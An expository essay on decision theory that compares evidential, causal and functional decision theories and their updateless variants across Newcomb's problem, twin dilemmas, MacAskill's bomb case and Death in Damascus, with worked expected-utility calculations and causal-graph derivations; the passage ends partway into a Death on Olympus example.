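Philosophers have often discussed updateless CDT, under names such as "policy-CDT". An experimenter could estimate the probabilities it requires by randomly assigning rules, instead of acts, to agents. Updateless EDT requires only probabilities that include the agent's rule, so its followers don't have to discover any logical arrows. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. Followers of updateful FDT, which is less familiar, choose an act, but their graph has an arrow from the act to the rule. Choosing an act therefore determines the rule and anything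 else that depends on it, such as a twin's choice.

MacDermott and colleagues give these verdicts:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **CDT** | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| **Updateful FDT** | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| **Updateless EDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| **Updateless CDT** | One box | One box | Defect |
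| **FDT** | One box | One box | Cooperate |

(A sentence elsewhere in their paper has CDT taking one box in transparent Newcomb. It is a slip, since the formula gives two boxes, as the table does.)

In transparent Newcomb, followers of all three updateful theories take both boxes and followers of all three updateless theories take one, whichever kind of dependence they recognise. An updateless CDT agent has no logical arrows in her graph, but she still takes one box because her rule physically influenced the predictor and she evaluates rules without assuming that the million is there. So Fiona leaves the visible $1,000 because she is updateless, not because she considers counterpossibles or the outputs of mathematical functions.

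The twin dilemma divides the theories differently. Followers of CDT and updateless CDT defect, while followers of the other theories cooperate. The twins observe nothing before they choose, so an updateless agent has no observation to disregard, and a causal theorist who wants to cooperate has to change her view of dependence. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same holds for twins playing any game in which each player makes a single choice without observing anything first.

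In ordinary Newcomb's problem, only the CDT agent takes both boxes. She would take one if she either added logical arrows to her graph or chose a rule instead of an act. Conditioning on observations makes no difference, since she has no relevant ones. "Updateless" covers two changes, choosing rules and not conditioning on observations, and only the first affects her choice in ordinary Newcomb. In transparent Newcomb, she needs both changes to take one box. If she chose among rules but kept her observation, she would compare them on the assumption that the million was in front of her, and would pick a rule of taking both boxes.

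An argument for one-boxing in ordinary Newcomb's problem is therefore weak support for FDT in particular, because followers of five of the six theories one-box. An argument for FDT over updateless CDT needs a case like the twin dilemma, and an argument for FDT over EDT needs a case like transparent Newcomb. In all three problems, followers of FDT and updateless EDT act alike, as do followers of updateful FDT and EDT. MacDermott and colleagues expect followers of EDT and updateful FDT to act differently in XOR blackmail, where paying the blackmailer would be evidence of a good outcome but would not help bring it about.

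### Garrabrant's three axes

The six theories simplify an earlier scheme with eight. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted a conversation between MIRI researchers and staff of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021). In it, Scott Garrabrant describes a cube whose three axes are whether an agent conditions or intervenes, whether she is updateful or updateless, and whether she thinks of herself as a physical object or as an algorithm. He thinks the 2017 paper on FDT is mainly about the third axis, and sees it as an attempt to persuade philosophers to identify with their algorithms.

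MacDermott and colleagues fold that last axis into the choice of dependence, because they think it makes no difference for agents that use conditioning. This merges two pairs of corners on Garrabrant's cube, reducing eight theories to six. A remark in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, a thread of notes on LessWrong, fits this reasoning. DiGiovanni is puzzled that so many people there are confident that they are algorithms. He says the intuition that one should cooperate with an exact copy doesn't establish this, because someone who thinks of herself as a physical object and follows EDT will also cooperate.

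Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, doesn't fit easily into the merged scheme. It is meant to be evidential, updateless and algorithmic, which should make it the same as updateless EDT, yet the two seem to differ on some problems. MacDermott and colleagues reply that Dai's theory lacks a formal definition, and that they prefer to class its notion of dependence as logical and causal. This keeps the number of theories at six, but it classifies Dai's theory differently from how he intended. The merger is convincing for agents who condition on ordinary probabilities, but less so for agents who condition on uncertain mathematical facts.

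In the same exchange, the MIRI researcher Abram Demski prefers to split the algorithm axis further, by whether an agent thinks she controls one body, the present act of every instance of herself, or her whole policy. Someone who holds the second view can get ordinary Newcomb right and still find transparent Newcomb baffling, because the predictor there responds to what the agent would do if she saw a full box, which is a fact about her policy.

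Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asks for a case that separates choosing a policy from being updateless, and Demski answers with *counterfactual mugging*. A comment on MacAskill's critique of FDT, discussed below, contains a simple version. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin. If the agent calls it correctly, she can claim $2. If she calls it wrongly, she is supposed to pay $1 but can back out. The predictor pays out on a win only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after losing. The agent calls heads and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of backing out was worth nothing. After the toss, paying simply costs her $1.

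This is harder to accept than one-boxing with transparent boxes, because the contents of the transparent box depend on the agent's policy, while the way the coin fell doesn't depend on anything about her. An agent who disregarded only observations that depend on her policy would leave the $1,000 behind but refuse to pay after the coin flip. To pay, she has to disregard the coin as well. Followers of timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, refuse to pay in such cases, which is one reason FDT and Dai's theory replaced it at MIRI.

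### The bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) builds the best-known objection to FDT around an observation that is much harder to disregard. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

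Eve and Carl both take Right and lose $100. Fiona takes Left because, if her function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill finds this more implausible than any of the odd recommendations of CDT or EDT. He proposes the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. Fiona violates this principle because she can see the bomb and still takes Left.

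A commenter on the post points out that the case depends on what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the predictor learned only what the agent does when Left is safe. What she does on seeing a bomb then has no effect on the prediction, and even Fiona takes Right. FDT recommends Left despite the bomb only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note.

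On that reading, we can compare the two policies in advance. Someone whose policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb loses nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and then she burns to death. Someone whose policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb pays $100 almost every time. The Left policy has the higher expected utility if burning to death is less bad for her than losing $100 × 10²⁴, or $10²⁶. FDT doesn't require her to value her life at less than that. But an agent who put no finite dollar value on her life could never accept even a slight risk of death to save money, whereas people accept one when they drive across town to save $100.

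Demski defends FDT along these lines in the comments on MacAskill's post. He holds that one should judge a policy by its expected utility under the prior, the probabilities that define the problem before the agent observes anything. By that standard, the agent who takes Left has made an excellent bet and lost. He argues that calling her choice irrational because she can now see the bomb is like calling a good gamble irrational because one now knows how the dice fell. But a gambler places her bet before the dice fall, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still take the safe box. The comparison supports his defense only if she should regard her policy as already settled, which MacAskill denies.

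MacAskill also objects that judging by the prior leads to silly choices in everyday life. Suppose an agent thinks she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. By her prior, he says, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies convincingly that a policy can assign different acts to different observations, so she can adopt the policy of eating whichever she turns out to prefer. If she was 60% confident that she would prefer avocado, and she values the sandwich she prefers at 1 and the other at 0, always choosing avocado has an expected value of 0.6 by her prior, while choosing by taste has an expected value of 1. Nobody is predicting what she would do after a different tasting, so the act that the best policy assigns is also the best act after updating. The two can differ only when what happens after one observation depends on what she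 would have done after another.

The six formulas show that the bomb threatens FDT's updatelessness rather than its use of logical dependence. An updateful FDT agent believes in logical arrows, but she conditions on seeing the bomb. Given the bomb, taking Left means burning whatever the simulation did, so she takes Right. An updateless CDT agent doesn't believe in logical arrows, but her policy physically influenced the simulation, and she evaluates policies without conditioning on the bomb. She therefore takes Left, as does an updateless EDT agent. The theories divided the same way over the transparent boxes. Someone appalled by Fiona's choice can therefore still accept all of FDT's conclusions about twins and calculators. Demski similarly says that his defence needs no exotic counterfactuals, since one can describe the bomb as an ordinary one-player game and look for the best strategy from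 the start.

Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker to pay, as another commenter observes, because she is certain that she is safe in town and that paying will cost her $1,000. Anyone who uses the principle against FDT in the bomb case has to accept that verdict too. People may react so differently to the two cases because a traveller who follows the updateless policy nearly always reaches town, and the $1,000 she pays is small compared with the benefit she has actually received. An agent who follows the policy in the bomb case dies in the one situation it was supposed to prevent, and the policy's benefits arise only in situations that didn't happen.

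Some of the commenters try to soften this by suggesting that the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, choosing Left could keep the bomb out of the real person's box. But that gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares about the real person as much as about herself. A selfish agent would take Right, because taking Left does her no harm if she is the simulation and kills her if she isn't. Before she opened her eyes, she might still have preferred to bind herself to taking Left. But she didn't, so the question is still whether she should act as though she had.

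The defence also requires a definite prior by which to judge policies. The bomb story provides one because it states the predictor's error rate. Real agents have learned a great deal before they first think about decision theory, and it is unclear how much of it they should set aside. In the exchange with Open Philanthropy, Demski calls this a basic problem for updatelessness and wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a succession of partly coherent beliefs. He thinks it is reasonable to believe that updatelessness is doomed and that another reason is needed to pay in counterfactual mugging. By contrast, he sees hardly any disagreement about identifying with one's algorithm among people who have thought about it much, though that remark prompted DiGiovanni's question.

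## When do the three theories assign the same expected utilities?

When agents have observed nothing relevant to a choice, they can't disagree about whether to disregard their observations. Eve (EDT), Carl (CDT) and Fiona (FDT) can then differ only over what varies with the choice, and for most choices they don't differ at all. Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which their expected utilities must coincide: the act has to cause every correlation between itself and other variables. They allow one exception, the output of the agent's decision function, on which the act may depend. When the condition holds, then for every act a,

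E[V | A = a] = E[V | do(A = a)] = E[V | do(F = a)]

The exception is harmless because the condition still fails whenever the output F influences something besides the act, such as a prediction. The act would then correlate with that thing without causing it.

### A journey to work

Suppose three agents, each following one of the theories, must choose between the train and the bus. The train arrives on time 90% of the time and the bus 70%. Arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 0, and the train ticket costs 1 more.

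Eve expects a 90% chance of arriving on time if she takes the train, because 90% of people in her position who take it do, solely because the trains are punctual. Carl sets his act to "train" and cuts the arrows into it, but cutting them doesn't change his chance of arriving on time. Fiona sets her function's output to "train", which makes her board the train and has no other direct effect in her graph. All three value the train at 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and the bus at 0.7 × 10 = 7, so they take the train. Because of choices like this, MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) can describe FDT as usually behaving much as CDT does.

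Two small changes to the story make the theories disagree in different ways. First, suppose that thousands of commuters reason exactly as the agent does, and that if they all take the train, the crowds reduce its punctuality to 60%. Eve and Fiona now value the train at 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, and they take the bus. Carl estimates how many others will take the train and uses the same estimate to evaluate both of his options.

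Now remove the crowds and suppose that half of all commuters are tired without noticing it. Tired people take the train 80% of the time and rested people 20%. Tired people also dawdle, so they arrive on time in 80% of train journeys and 60% of bus journeys, against 100% and 80% for rested people. The averages are still 90% and 70%, so Carl and Fiona still value the train at 8 and the bus at 7. Eve reasons that if she takes the train she is probably tired. Her chance of arriving on time is 84% by train and 76% by bus, which makes the train worth 7.4 and the bus 7.6, so she takes the bus. (The smoking lesion problem has the same structure.)

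The condition that Yudkowsky and Soares give is stricter than necessary. If train passengers tended to wear darker coats, taking the train would correlate with something it didn't cause, but the three expected utilities would still match because coats don't affect punctuality. A more exact condition for each pair of theories must cover only the connections between the act and utility.

### Deriving the pairwise conditions

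Pearl's rules for the do-operator specify when one may replace an intervention with an observation, or drop it. They rely on back-door paths. *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022) defines a back-door path from A to V as a path that starts with an arrow pointing into A, whichever way the later arrows point. Such a path carries a correlation only if no node blocks it. A collider, which is a node where two arrows on the path meet head to head, blocks the path until one learns its value or the value of something downstream of it. For example, illness and a signal failure can each make a commuter late, but neither is evidence about the other until one learns that she was late. Any other node on a path blocks it once its value is known. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) reviews these definitions. For an agent with no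 observations, only colliders block paths.

By Pearl's rule 2, as *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) restates it, one may exchange doing for seeing when no open back-door path joins the variable to the outcome. This gives the condition for **EDT and CDT** in one step:

- E[V | A = a] = E[V | do(A = a)], if no open back-door path joins A and V.

The derivation for FDT and CDT assumes that the act always matches the function's output. It also needs rule 3, which *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (2013) states alongside rule 2. When there are no observations, rule 3 lets one delete an intervention that has no remaining route to the outcome.

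- E[V | do(F = a)] = E[V | do(F = a), A = a], because setting the output to a guarantees the act a.
- This equals E[V | do(F = a), do(A = a)] by rule 2. Only the output influences the act, so every back-door path from A runs through F, and fixing F blocks it.
- This equals E[V | do(A = a)] by rule 3, if F reaches V only through A.

For **FDT and EDT**, the act must again match the output:

- E[V | A = a] = E[V | F = a], because the act and the output are equally good evidence of each other.
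- This equals E[V | do(F = a)] by rule 2, if no open back-door path joins F and V. In other words, nothing upstream of the output may also correlate with utility by another route.

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, since two correlations of opposite sign could cancel exactly. Leaving such coincidences aside, the equalities hold in these cases:

| | EDT = CDT | FDT = CDT | FDT = EDT |
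|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary journey** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Commuters who reason alike** | No | No | Yes |
| **Unnoticed tiredness** | No | Yes | No |
| **Newcomb's problem** | No | No | Yes |

In Newcomb's problem, F (the output of the agent's decision function) affects the winnings through the prediction as well as through the act, so Carl (CDT) assigns different expected utilities from Eve (EDT) and Fiona (FDT). Fiona's expected utilities are the same as Eve's because nothing influences F.

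The table has no row in which EDT and CDT agree and FDT differs from both. Without observations, effects would have to cancel exactly to produce such a case, because any route from F to V that bypasses A also creates an open back-door path from A to V. In the transparent-box problem, Fiona differed from both Eve and Carl only because they conditioned on seeing the million, which blocked that path for them.

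### Agreeing on the act at different values

Equal expected utilities guarantee equal verdicts, but agents can also reach the same verdict from different expected utilities. Newcomb's problem with a poor predictor is an example. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice the agent makes. Eve takes one box if

R × $1,000,000 > (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Moving the R terms to one side gives 2R > 1.001, so R must exceed 0.5005. Neal (2026) derives this threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* and notes that it rises to only 0.55 if the large prize is ten times the small one. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Fiona has the same threshold if the predictor forecasts the output of her function.

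With a predictor who is right 50.02% of the time, Eve and Fiona value taking one box at $500,200 and taking both at $500,800. Like Carl, they take both, but they expect to gain only $600 by doing so, while he expects to gain $1,000 because he ignores the correlation between the choice and the prediction.

Nozick thought that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would take one. At 60% accuracy, Eve values taking one box at $600,000 and taking both at $401,000. Someone who takes one box at 99% accuracy but both at 60% is therefore not following EDT, unless she doubts that the 60% applies to her. She may well doubt it because, as Neal observes, it is easy to suspect that you are an exception when a predictor often fails, and much harder when it fails once in 10,000 cases.

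A predictor's overall accuracy can also be a poor guide to Eve's choice. She takes one box when the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing exceeds the probability that it is full given two-boxing by more than 0.001, the ratio of the prizes. If the predictor has the same accuracy R for one-boxers and two-boxers, the difference is R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1, which gives the 50.05% threshold again. But if 99% of participants take both boxes and the predictor always forecasts "both", the predictor is right 99% of the time and the opaque box is always empty. All three agents then value one box at nothing and both boxes at $1,000.

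The difference must also remain once we account for everything else the agent knows. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A contestant mentions that Cassandra asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, which she is. Her classmates have just scoffed at somebody for taking one box. She takes both and finds the opaque box empty. Viger, Hefer and Viger seem to be mocking her, but Neal points out that she could work out beforehand that the box was empty, because she knew the answer that the prediction was based on. In the graph, that knowledge blocks the back-door path. Eve would agree with Carl that the contestant should take both boxes, despite Cassandra's record.

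### A predictor who sometimes simulates and sometimes reads a gene

In one example, the three theories can assign the same expected utilities or three different ones, depending on two numbers, w and g. With probability w, the predictor runs the agent's algorithm and forecasts her choice perfectly. Otherwise, the predictor reads one of the agent's genes, as in a problem from the LessWrong post *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, and fills the opaque box if the agent has the variant that is more common among one-boxers. The strength of this link, g, is the share of one-boxers who have that variant minus the share of two-boxers who do. The agent can't tell which variant she has or which method the predictor used.

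For Eve, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 1 if the predictor ran a simulation and by g if she read the gene. For Fiona, it raises the probability by 1 in the first case and by nothing in the second, since her function's output doesn't affect her genes. Carl leaves the probability alone in both cases. One-boxing therefore beats two-boxing by these amounts:

- EDT: $1,000,000 × (w + (1 − w)g) − $1,000
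- FDT: $1,000,000 × w − $1,000
- CDT: −$1,000

Eve takes one box if w + (1 − w)g exceeds 0.001. Fiona does so if w alone exceeds 0.001, and Carl never does.

Suppose that 95% of one-boxers and 5% of two-boxers have the variant, so that g = 0.9, and that each agent starts out thinking she is equally likely to make either choice. Her chance of having the variant is then 50%. The expected utilities for a small and a large value of w are:

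| | One box | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **w = 0.0005** | | | |
| Eve (EDT) | $950,025 | $50,975 | One box |
| Fiona (FDT) | $500,250 | $500,750 | Both boxes |
| Carl (CDT) | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |
| **w = 0.5** | | | |
| Eve (EDT) | $975,000 | $26,000 | One box |
| Fiona (FDT) | $750,000 | $251,000 | One box |
| Carl (CDT) | $500,000 | $501,000 | Both boxes |

With w = 0.0005, Fiona sides with Carl, although she sees half as much to gain from the second box. The other $500 is the value to her of one chance in 2,000 that the predictor ran a simulation. With w = 0.5, she sides with Eve, but values one-boxing at $225,000 less because she doesn't count it as good news about her genes. (If Fiona began by thinking that she would probably one-box, she would also think that she probably had the variant. Both of her figures would rise by the same amount, and her choice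 would stay the same.)

The predictor's accuracy hardly changes between the two cases, from about 95% in the first to 97.5% in the second. Eve only needs to know this accuracy, but Fiona also needs to know how the predictor achieves it.

The expected utilities are the same only at extreme values of w and g. If w = 1, Eve and Fiona both value taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking two at $1,000. They also agree for any w if g = 0, because the gene then provides Eve with no evidence. If w = 0, Fiona's expected utilities match Carl's, because her output then affects the money only through her action. If w and g are both 0, all three agents assign the same expected utilities.

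So far, Eve has taken one box whenever Fiona has, but she may not if g is negative. Suppose a predictor who reads the gene fills the box for people with the two-boxers' variant instead, so that g = −0.9, and let w = 0.4. Then w + (1 − w)g = 0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14, so Eve takes both boxes, while Fiona still takes one.

Fiona's threshold also follows from an analysis that doesn't use logical dependence. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) imagines a policymaker who could change which theory a whole population follows, and models the effect of a person's decision theory on the prediction as ordinary physical causation. In Newcomb's problem, the policymaker should prefer CDT to EDT if switching the population from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. In the mixed case, the switch would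 change the simulations but not the genes, so it would raise that chance by exactly w, and the policymaker's threshold for w would be 0.001.

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT has implausible discontinuities, because a slight change that turns a statistical regularity into a prediction can reverse what an agent should do. In the mixed case, Fiona's choice does switch abruptly at w = 0.001, but her expected gain from one-boxing rises smoothly with w and is zero at that point, so a slight error about w there reduces her expected utility by almost nothing. Any theory that maximises expected utility has switching points of this kind. This answers the objection for a known mixture of two clear cases. MacAskill also imagines a single physical process that gradually becomes more like a predictor. To handle that case, Fiona would need a measure of partial dependence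 in place of w, and nobody has supplied one.

### What the equalities assume

Both equalities that involve FDT assume that the function's output reliably leads to the corresponding act. Suppose that commuters absent-mindedly board the wrong vehicle 1% of the time. Fiona then values the output "train" at 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 7 = 7.99, while Carl still values the act of taking the train at 8. The difference is trivial here, but it could matter if deciding to walk along a mountain ridge led to a fatal fall one time in 100. Fiona would include the risk of falling in her calculation, but Carl would omit it if he defined his option as "walk along the ridge", because he would imagine himself completing the walk. He could remove the discrepancy by treating the attempt as his act.

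Eve's figures match Fiona's only if the act is also good evidence of the function's output. Suppose Eve thinks that her function has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning "one box", and that her body departs from the output 1% of the time. If she learned that she had taken one box, she should conclude that it was probably a slip, since the probability that her function had returned "one box" would be only about 9%. If the predictor forecasts the output with 99% accuracy, Eve values one-boxing at about $98,000, while Fiona still values it at about $990,000.

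When participants randomise, a predictor can be accurate even though a participant's act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box. In an example of Neal's, half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart, and predicts each group's more common choice, is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can infer that the million is there whichever choice her randomiser produces, so an evidential theorist in her position would do better to take both boxes.

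The derivations also compare the three quantities within a single model. If Carl believes that the train is punctual and Eve doesn't, they will value it differently for reasons unrelated to decision theory. Agents who shared a false model would still satisfy the equalities, but we could not calculate their expected utilities from a true description of the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that each agent's model is accurate. This assumption is demanding in the mixed case, because g = 0.9 describes a population in which people with different genes tend to choose differently. If everyone followed EDT and took one box, the gene would no longer predict anything, and an accurate model would have to reflect that.

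Finally, Eve needs to give every act a nonzero probability, as she did in Newcomb's problem, or she will have no expected utility to compare with Carl's and Fiona's. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Wolfgang Spohn with observing that a suitable choice of prior probabilities can make Eve do anything. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) notes that Pearl's rules require something stronger, that every combination of values in the model has a positive probability. An act that always matches the function's output violates this, since the function never returns "train" when she takes the bus. The derivations above still hold, provided that the model also specifies what each act would lead to in every circumstance, because they condition only on acts and outputs that match.

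## When does functional decision theory part from causal decision theory?

FDT and CDT part when the output of an agent's decision function affects her winnings other than through her own act. For example, her twin may run the same function, or a predictor may have simulated it or worked out roughly what it would return. This effect can be indirect. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor who knows nothing about how the agent thinks and looks her up in an appointment book. Levinstein and Soares argue that if the book is reliable, its entry still depends on her function, since the entry is "Damascus" because her function returns "stay in Damascus".

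### The arrows in the twin dilemma

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the second route runs through the twin:

```
                    +---->  A: her act  -----------+
                    |                              |
F: output of the ---+                              +---->  V: winnings
shared function     |                              |
                    +---->  T: her twin's act  ----+
```

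To evaluate cooperating, Carl sets A to "cooperate" and deletes the arrow from F to A. He keeps the other three arrows, including the one from F to T, but F doesn't change, so T doesn't either. Fiona sets F to "cooperate" and keeps all four arrows, so A and T both change.

Carl knows that he and his twin are alike, and he would bet that they will make the same choice. But when he evaluates cooperating, he imagines that his own act differs from the output of the function that produces it, while his twin's act still matches that output.

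Carl reads F as a physical fact, such as the genes and upbringing that gave the twins the same psychology. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop the same decision theory. If one player came from each species, Carl would know of nothing physical that connects their choices, so his graph would have no common cause. Fiona's graph would be the same as it is for twins, because both players would still compute the same function.

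### The dominance argument

Carl's defenders have an argument for holding the other party's choice fixed. In Newcomb's problem it runs as follows:

1. The predictor has left, and nothing the agent does now will physically affect what is in the opaque box.
2. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the million is there.
3. If one act is better than another in every possible state of the world, and neither act affects which state obtains, the agent shouldn't choose the worse act.
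4. So she should take both boxes.

The third step needs the condition that the choice doesn't affect the state. Without it, the student in the exam example would conclude that she shouldn't study.

Schwarz, writing on his blog about Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, traces the argument to the more general principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act she knows would leave her worse off than some alternative she can identify. The principle is attractive partly because it requires no probabilities, so the agent can apply it without any idea of how accurate the predictor is.

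Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each way of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance. This is relevant to the condition in the third step, which fails for Fiona because the contents of the opaque box depend on the output she is choosing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare changing the act while holding the prediction fixed to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

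This reply neutralises the argument without defeating it. The argument can't persuade somebody who doubts that physical influence is the only kind that matters. But the reply gives no reason to think that other kinds do matter, and the rival notions of dominance aren't equally strong. To build a dominance argument of her own, Fiona needs states that don't depend on her output. Whether the predictor is right or wrong will serve:

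| | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns. Fiona prefers one-boxing, the top row, only because she gives the left column a probability of 99%. One-boxing dominates, in her sense, only if the predictor is perfect and the right-hand column disappears. If the predictor is fallible, switching to two boxes lowers her expected winnings but not her winnings in every state, so a causal theorist can fairly say that only two-boxing has a dominance argument in the ordinary sense. To defeat that argument, Fiona's defenders need a case where holding the prediction fixed leads to a choice that even causal theorists find hard to accept.

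### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper popularised a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death turns out to have had the appointment all along. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts people's movements perfectly and works from an appointment book. The agent dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow. She values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. Counting the $1,000 as a gain if she stays gives this table:

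| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The four amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but they are arranged so that neither row dominates. Fiona considers only the top left and bottom right cells, because Death's entry changes with her output. She stays and dies, but saves $1,000.

Carl holds Death's location fixed. If d is his probability that Death will be in Damascus, he values staying at $1,000 + (1 − d) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at d × $1,000,000. Suppose he is 90% confident that he will stay. Since Death is a perfect predictor, d is also 0.9. Staying is then worth $101,000 to him and fleeing $900,000, so he decides to flee. But once he is 90% confident that he will flee, d falls to 0.1. Staying is now worth $901,000 and fleeing $100,000, so he wants to stay.

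*Can you control the past?* points out that CDT is ambiguous about whether an agent should keep recalculating in this way until her beliefs settle. Recalculating makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, because Carl prefers two boxes whatever probabilities he assigns, but here it keeps reversing his choice. He could hold on to a false belief about where he is going, recalculate until Death arrives, or stop at an arbitrary point.

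James Joyce proposes a more principled way out. An agent who finds that fleeing looks better has learned something about herself, since she expects to do what looks better. She should become somewhat more confident that she will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo, and then recalculate. If she adjusts gradually, she reaches an equilibrium where the two options look equally good:

$1,000 + (1 − d) × $1,000,000 = d × $1,000,000

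This gives d = 0.5005. She is then 50.05% confident of staying and 49.95% confident of fleeing, and she values each option at $500,500.

Causal theorists disagree about what she should do next. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits her to go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what she should believe at this point. Levinstein and Soares object that a decision theory ought to guide action. She could use a mental randomiser to choose, but Death can predict that too. If she uses the equilibrium probabilities, she dies for certain, and 49.95% of the time she also pays $1,000 to go to Aleppo.

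Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. They say that any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason for going to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is true only if he imagines changing his mind without also imagining a different entry in Death's book.

### A coin that Death can't predict

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed adds another option and presents the resulting case as a counterexample to CDT. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent can buy a truly random coin for $1. If she lets the coin decide where she goes, Death can predict her destination no better than chance, so she has a 50% chance of survival.

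Carl refuses to buy it. His values for staying and fleeing add up to $1,001,000 whatever d is, so at least one is $500,500 or more. He values the coin at $500,499, which is half that total, less the $1 price. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* explains that somebody who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city is already 50% confident that she would survive if she stayed. The coin therefore doesn't seem to improve her odds, although tossing it would cut her chance of death from about 1 to about 1/2.

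Like Carl, Fiona values the coin at $500,499, but she buys it because she compares this with the $1,000 she would get by staying. Carl knows that he will die if he refuses the coin, yet he evaluates staying as though he had an even chance of survival. Yudkowsky and Soares take this mismatch between his beliefs and his hypotheticals as evidence that the hypotheticals are wrong.

The coin puts more pressure on CDT than Newcomb's problem does. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that she did as well as she could have done with that box. If Carl stays and meets Death in Damascus, he has to admit, by his own hypotheticals, that buying the coin would have been better. He could have foreseen this as soon as he settled on staying. (He would also say that fleeing would have been better still, which is why his deliberation was unstable.)

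### What causal theorists can say

In a note, Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Such a version could keep the principle that Schwarz says underlies two-boxing, which forbids an act only if the agent knows that a specific alternative would be better. Going to the city where Death isn't would be better than tossing the coin, but she doesn't know which city that is. A causal theorist could therefore buy the coin and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

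It is less clear what rule would tell her to buy the coin. Schwarz assumes that defenders of CDT should accept a condition called *ratifiability*, under which an agent may choose an act only if it maximises expected utility given that she chooses it. Buying the coin fails this test, because one of the cities is always worth at least $1 more by Carl's calculation. Staying and fleeing also fail. When no act passes, Schwarz thinks the agent should remain undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than her indecision.

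Whether the coin looks better than indecision depends on how she values indecision. If she uses Carl's hypotheticals, which value it at $500,500, she still has no reason to buy the coin. If she uses what she expects to happen while she remains undecided, which is almost certain death, the coin is well worth buying. But then she is taking into account the correlation between her state of mind and Death's location, which she is otherwise supposed to ignore under CDT.

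Causal theorists haven't agreed on how to handle such cases. Arntzenius and Wallace defend CDT with an account in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer argues that this defence often relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's account. Schwarz also discusses two 2021 papers, one by Oesterheld and Conitzer and one by Gallow, which suggest that CDT gives bad advice in some sequences of choices.

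Levinstein and Soares therefore offer a case that doesn't depend on how the causal theorist handles instability. In *Death on Olympus*, the agent can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or she can pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk to the gods, which is worth $1,501.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
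|---|---|---|---|
| **Go to Aleppo** | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Stay in Damascus** | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

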